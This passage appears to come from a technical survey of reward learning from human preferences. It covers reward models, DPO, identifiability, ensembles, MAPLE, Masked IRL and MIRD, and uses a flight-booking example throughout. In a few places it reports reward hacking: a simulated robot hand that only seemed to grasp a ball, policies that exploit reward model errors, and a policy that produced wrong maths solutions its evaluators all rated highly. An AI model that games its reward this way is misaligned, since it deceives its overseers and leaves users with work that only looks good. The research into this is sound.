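2. Fit a reward model r̂, usually a neural network, by minimising −Σ log P(preferred outcome beats rejected outcome | r̂).
3. Train a policy to maximise r̂, typically with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The second stage makes the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as possible. If people choose C over A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 25 × ln(73/27), or about $25. A single comparison doesn't determine a gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. For tasks with many steps, people compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and the standard model adds up the rewards within each segment.

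Researchers were training agents on comparisons of trajectories by 2012. Christiano and colleagues did so with deep neural networks in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to large language models in 2022. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained on preferences as the most common way to learn a reward from labelled data. Another language model now often supplies the labels. Some reward models score each step of an argument instead of the whole answer. Developers also compute rewards without preferences, by checking a mathematical answer, running tests on code, or having a judge model grade a response.

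### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical fact about the third stage. Write π_ref for the original model and τ for the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

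where y is a response and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ·log Z

Z is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for each comparison therefore depends only on how much more or less likely the policy makes each response than the original model did.

DPO removes a stage of training but still learns a single reward, which is implicit in the policy. To examine that reward, a reader has to reconstruct it from the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's.

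### One comparison between flights A and C

Preferences don't have to produce a single reward. A system can use a comparison as evidence about a candidate set, just as it uses a sentence. Suppose the traveller has said "cheapest", so the agent's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent then shows flights A and C, and the traveller prefers C. With choice noise of $25, the update is:

| Reward | Before | C's reward minus A's | Probability of preferring C | Product | After |
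|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.7 | −25 | 0.27 | 0.188 | **0.43** |
| R2 | 0.2 | +25 | 0.73 | 0.146 | **0.34** |
| R3 | 0.1 | +175 | 0.999 | 0.100 | **0.23** |

The agent is now less certain, because the traveller's choice was evidence against the leading candidate. The entropy of its probabilities has risen from 1.16 to 1.54 bits. Averaged over both possible answers, this comparison provides about 0.23 bits of information, much less than the 0.88 bits from a truthful answer to "Is the price all that matters?"

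An agent that maximises expected reward books C, which scores −135, against −150 for B and −173 for A. But an agent that follows the most probable candidate still uses R1, so it books A, the flight the traveller has just rejected. Ordinary reward fitting would choose the candidate that best fits the comparison, which is R3, the least probable of the three. R3 leads to a sensible booking here, but the agent would be treating a $200 lateness penalty as established after one answer that R2 fits almost as well.

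### What unlimited data would leave open

More comparisons would narrow the set further, but some differences between rewards never affect the answers. In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues calculated what remains ambiguous after unlimited data of various kinds. They assumed that people behave exactly as the model of choice predicts and that the system knows β.

| Unlimited data | What it leaves open |
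|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the reward for transitions that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the reward for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, plus the scale of the reward, and possibly more |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Any potential shaping, how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, and the reward for unreachable transitions |
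| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that preserves the best actions in the states the demonstrator visits |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes indicates how large the gaps in reward are. An error-free traveller with R2 always prefers C to A, whether the difference is $25 or $2,500. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example where the size of the gap affects which action is best. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, error-free comparisons of the results rank the prize first, then the safe result, then the loss.

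The fourth row of the table can cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose a connecting flight arrives late half of the time. One reward gives −100 for arriving on time and −300 for arriving late, and another gives −200 either way. Both average −200, so demonstrations that show who books this flight can't distinguish them. If a new timetable cuts the chance of lateness to 10%, the first reward averages −120 and the second still averages −200. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign any expected values. Comparisons avoid this problem, because people can compare an on-time arrival with a late one directly. They still don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen in the training environment, such as crossing lava where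 there was none.

If the aim is only to find the best policy in the same environment, all of these sources are sufficient except error-free comparisons. Skalse and colleagues also show that two sources together leave fewer candidate reward functions than either does alone, provided each rules out some that the other does not.

Words are not among the sources they analyse, but the same reasoning applies. If travellers with a $200 lateness penalty and travellers with a $500 penalty choose the same words equally often, no number of requests can tell them apart. Comparisons between flights can in principle, but the number needed depends on the pair of flights. When choosing between A and C, a traveller with the $200 penalty picks A about once in 1,100 times and one with the $500 penalty almost never does, so a system would need thousands of answers. A choice between A and a $300 flight that arrives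 on time is far more informative, because the traveller with the smaller penalty picks the $300 flight 40% of the time and the other traveller almost always picks it.

### What the sum of rewards misses

Knox and colleagues object to the standard model because it scores a segment only by the rewards within it. For example, in one clip a fast car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape, and in another it heads for a brick wall but the clip ends before it hits. Only the first clip contains a penalty, for the scrape, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the second, although most would presumably prefer the first.

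Their alternative assumes that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the results of actions are certain, this is

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (Σ r + V\*(end))

where V\* is the best return available from a state and the sum covers the rewards in segment σ. The car that is about to crash has a very low V\*(end), so its clip has high regret. Putting minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the new model.

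They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind always identify a reward with the right optimal policies, whether or not the choices contain errors. The standard model lacks this guarantee in three situations. The first is error-free choice, as in the example with the prize. The second is tasks that can end at different times. If both segments in a pair have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but it can change the optimal policy from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues, who also allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, including empty ones. The third is segments of one step, which provide no information about the discount rate. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models used one-step segments.

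The problem with constants also matters in practice. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, the standard model did catastrophically badly without a workaround. They also collected people's preferences on a delivery task, and their own model predicted these better than the standard model and led to better policies. But their model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in fields they know little about. For complete flights with known outcomes, the two models give the same probabilities, so the update for A and C is unaffected.

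### When people misjudge what they are comparing

Both models also assume that people know what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

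The same thing could happen if a booking screen shows prices and travel times but hides arrival times. A traveller with R3 who assumes that both A and C arrive on time will probably choose A, because it costs $25 less. If the agent thinks the traveller knew that A was late, it lowers the probability of R3, the correct reward, from 0.1 to about 0.0002. If it knows what the traveller believed, it raises the probability slightly, to 0.11.

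Lang and Forré propose modelling these beliefs. In their theoretical work, a person values a trajectory by its features, but gives feedback based on the features they think it has. A system that knows how observations lead to beliefs can attribute the approval to the imagined on-time flight and learn from that. They also work out what remains ambiguous and when the ambiguity disappears. Nobody can write down all of a person's features and beliefs exactly, so they make a preliminary suggestion to use large pretrained models to construct a belief model broad enough to include the true one.

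Demonstrations have a similar weakness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences will ever be completely accurate. For example, people discount the future and treat risk differently than the standard models assume. The paper cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

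### What one reward does to several travellers

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward. Suppose 70% of the travellers who say "cheapest" hold R1, 20% hold R2 and 10% hold R3, with choice noise of $25 as before. Travellers then choose A over C 57% of the time and A over B 66% of the time. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from all three pairs therefore ranks A first, even though C has a higher average reward across these travellers (−127) than A (−132).

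The two rankings differ because each comparison counts as one vote. A traveller with R3, who would lose $175 if the agent booked A, has hardly more influence on the fitted gap than someone who would lose $75. If the answers were grouped by person, the system could detect that some travellers lose a lot from A. Pooling discards this information, and the fitted reward does not show that the travellers disagree.

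### Overoptimisation and ensembles

A fitted reward model is most reliable for outcomes like those in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes how policies inevitably produce responses outside that distribution as they change. Some of these responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Further training then raises the predicted reward while the true quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation. *UMM-RM* (2025) says overoptimisation is especially likely when the reward model is too small or has too little data.

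A common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and lower the score wherever they disagree. This takes a lot of compute, so lighter versions share most of one network and give it several output layers, or train small add-on modules for each member. Another approach averages the members' weights into one model. *RewardUQ* (2026) sorts existing methods by how they use the uncertainty, since some penalise doubtful samples and others filter them out. It also proposes judging these reward models by how well calibrated their uncertainty is, as well as by their accuracy.

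*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a single network, rather than several, to predict quantiles of the reward, such as the value that the true reward has a 10% chance of falling below. The median is the score, and the width of the interval between quantiles measures the uncertainty. Conformal prediction, which also produces the prediction sets for robot instructions, calibrates the interval, and the system uses the uncertainty during GRPO training. However, the coverage guarantee may no longer hold as the policy changes and its responses stop resembling the calibration examples.

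An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 options, the scoring errors had a variance of 1 and the top-scoring option was worth about 2.3. Suppose half of that variance comes from an error shared by all the reward models, and the other half from errors that are independent for each model.

| Number of models averaged | Error variance | Value of the top-scoring option |
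|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| No errors at all | 0 | 3.2 |

Using five models gives most of the available benefit, but adding more cannot remove the error they share. Penalizing disagreement between their outputs cannot remove it either, because the error is the same in all of them.

Experiments show the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied ensembles whose members share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, as well as ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Using human preference data, it found several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. It also notes that methods based on the limited number of preference pairs miss the uncertainty in the representations a model learns during pretraining. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) likewise concludes that ensembles can reduce reward hacking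 but are not sufficient.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to evaluate solutions to school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with one evaluator. The policy seems to have learned to produce incorrect solutions that all the evaluators rated highly.

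A candidate set can fail in the same way, since none of R1, R2 and a dozen variants of them penalizes lateness. But a person who looks at a short list of readable rewards may notice what is missing, which is much harder to do with five neural networks.

### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the usual versions: a candidate set inferred mainly from words, and a single reward model fitted to comparisons.

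| | Candidates inferred from words | Reward fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per person | One request and perhaps a few questions | Often thousands of comparisons, unless people share a reward model |
| Unseen situations | Covered if a candidate mentions the relevant feature | Depends on how the network generalises |
| Trade-offs | People rarely state them | Choices reveal them if the options are close enough |
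| Hidden criteria | Missed unless someone lists them | Can be learned without a name if evaluators notice them |
| Legibility to an overseer | Features and weights that people can read | A score without an explanation |
| Typical failure | Confidence in a wrong reading because the right one is missing | High scores for outcomes that only look good |

Comparisons have the clearest advantage when people recognise quality but can't define it. For example, many people can say which of two explanations is clearer, even if few could write down what makes an explanation clear. A neural reward model can learn from these judgements without anyone listing the criteria in advance. Developers have also used comparisons to train large models for years, whereas most of the evidence for inferring candidate rewards from words comes from small tasks. Individual choices can also be very informative when the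 space of rewards is small, as Qiu and colleagues' results with their Bayesian Assistant show.

Stating goals in words works best when the traveller is new, the task is rare, or the important situation has not come up yet. "I must be there before it starts" applies to every flight the agent considers. To learn the same thing from comparisons, the agent needs pairs that include late flights. Learning a separate reward model for each person also takes a lot of data. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked IRL* that a comparison carries at most one bit of information and that learning one reward function often takes thousands of them. An overseer can also read a candidate reward function with a $200 lateness penalty and object before the agent books anything.

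Some of the differences in the table come from whether the system keeps one reward or several, rather than from the kind of evidence it uses. Comparisons can update a set of candidates, as the flight example shows, and a sentence can produce a single reward, as in Eureka. Using words instead of comparisons therefore doesn't protect a system from committing to one reward too early, and a system that keeps several candidates can use both.

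### MAPLE: words first, then comparisons

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combine the two sources in almost the same way as the flight update. A language model converts a person's instructions into probabilities over rewards, and comparisons revise them:

P(w | comparisons, words) ∝ P(comparisons | w)·P(w | words)

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry formula. For the second, MAPLE prompts the language model several times for a list of weights over concepts such as safety, speed and scenery, then gives higher probability to weights that are close to these lists on average. After each comparison, the person can add an explanation, which changes the second factor. They can also skip a question that is too hard.

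Mahmud and colleagues tested this on route planning with real map data and on a simulated household robot. The baseline, B-REX, is a Bayesian method that learns only from comparisons. The table shows results after five comparisons with everyday language. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons the system predicted correctly. Extra cost is how much worse its plans were than the best ones under the true preferences.

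| Method | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | Household: accuracy | Household: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-REX, comparisons only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 3.90 |

In most cases, language cut the extra cost by roughly half or more. The exception is GPT-4o-mini on the household task, where the extra cost was almost three times that of B-REX even though accuracy was slightly higher. Mahmud and colleagues explain that the model inferred badly wrong weights for some instructions. Five comparisons evidently did not correct them. The result shows that a system can predict most comparisons correctly and still make poor plans.

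B-REX's accuracy approached MAPLE's as the number of comparisons grew towards 30, so language helped most when there were few comparisons. The direction of MAPLE's weights (their relative sizes) barely changed with more comparisons. Mahmud and colleagues take this to mean that language is almost enough to determine the direction, while comparisons calibrate the magnitude. But scaling all the weights equally doesn't change which route is best, so the later comparisons may have barely improved the plans. The direction may also have stayed stable because the language model's answers influenced it too strongly for the comparisons to correct.

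In a separate test, a language model screened out questions that the person probably couldn't answer, which raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. These experiments used only simulated people, whose preferences depended only on concepts MAPLE already had. Mahmud and colleagues suggest ways to add new concepts but leave instructions that need them to future work.

### Masked IRL: words that say what to ignore

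Hwang and colleagues combine words with demonstrations rather than with comparisons. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. In a demonstration where the arm goes around the laptop, it might also stay close to the person, so many rewards fit what it did. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" indicates which details matter.

A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers in the robot's state as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then minimises

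L_IRL + λ·Σ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The first term fits the demonstrations. The second penalises the reward function for responding to random changes in numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant. Because this is only a penalty, the demonstrations can partly override a wrong mark. Deleting the numbers outright worked poorly with these imperfect marks.

In simulation, the method did up to 15% better than the kind of language-conditioned reward learning that Fu and colleagues introduced, and used up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. On a real robot, the trajectories it selected had 44.8% less regret. These tests used 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, covering 50 preferences.

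For ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers it then marked as relevant, 70.5% were relevant, up from 53.1% with the original instruction. But it also missed 11.8% of the relevant numbers, up from 9.0%. Missing a relevant number seems worse here than marking an irrelevant one, because training penalizes a reward that depends on the missed numbers.

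A booking agent would face this problem often. If a language model marks only price as relevant to "cheapest", the penalty pushes the reward towards R1. The method works when people name everything that matters or make it obvious in their demonstrations. In these simulations, the instructions described the features in the true reward, or the demonstrations concerned a single feature.

Masked IRL also ends with one reward function, although it takes the instruction as an input. When several meanings fit, it adds them all to the training data. Suppose a traveller asks for something "cheap" and books C instead of A. The traveller may have meant "cheap but on time" or "cheap but not too long". A candidate set would keep these as alternatives and give each a probability, whereas Masked IRL would train on both as if each were a correct description of the booking.

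### When words and choices conflict

Multiplying the evidence from words and choices works if both models of the person are roughly right. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider what to do when at least one is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants the healthy avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Inference from her words confidently favours toast, while inference from her choices confidently favours cake. Perhaps she only said it to impress her friends, or she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation.

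In such cases, every reward makes one of the two pieces of evidence very unlikely, and Bayes' rule can give strange results. Suppose a traveller's words give R1, R2 and R3 probabilities of 0.9799, 0.02 and 0.0001, and the traveller's past choices give the same numbers in reverse order. With equal priors, multiplying them makes R2 the most probable at 67%, although each source gave it only 2%. This conclusion would be correct if both models were exactly right. If one of them is wrong, a simple average of the two, which gives 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, describes the situation much better.

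Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore recommend retreating to a broader distribution. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with the two conflicting rewards and produces each sample as follows:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each of which follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
3. Run inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

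The samples lead to behaviour between those that the two original rewards produce. If both original rewards make a robot use soap when it washes dishes, so does every sample, and the robot doesn't need to ask about soap. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that, whatever the true reward is, following any sample is at least as good on average as following the worse of the two original rewards.

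However, the true reward may not lie between the originals. Suppose the traveller's words suggest R2, with its penalty of $10 per hour, and past choices suggest R3, with its $200 lateness penalty. Each source could be right about one feature and wrong about the other. A variant called MIRD-IF therefore recombines the two rewards' weights feature by feature before it simulates the trajectories. Here this adds R1, which has neither penalty, and a new reward with both, which would suit a traveller who dislikes long trips and has to be on time.

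MIRD and MIRD-IF can lead to opposite actions. In one test, a robot has a single jar of flour. One reward function gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast require dough, but pasta requires plain flour. With MIRD, the robot makes dough, because optimizing either original reward leads to something made from dough. With MIRD-IF, it keeps the flour, because the values of 3 for cake and toast might both be wrong, in which case pasta would be the best choice.

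Which is better depends on how the sources go wrong. If they are right wherever they agree, the robot wastes time by leaving the flour alone, but if each weight can be wrong independently, making dough destroys an option that the person may want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods, none of which has every property they wanted, and tested them only in this small kitchen. They did not test whether the broader distributions help a system ask better questions, although that is one of the main reasons to retreat to uncertainty. They do give an example with four flights: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually preferred cheaper ones. Each flight is best for some value of her time, so they suggest that the assistant keep all four open and ask her before booking.
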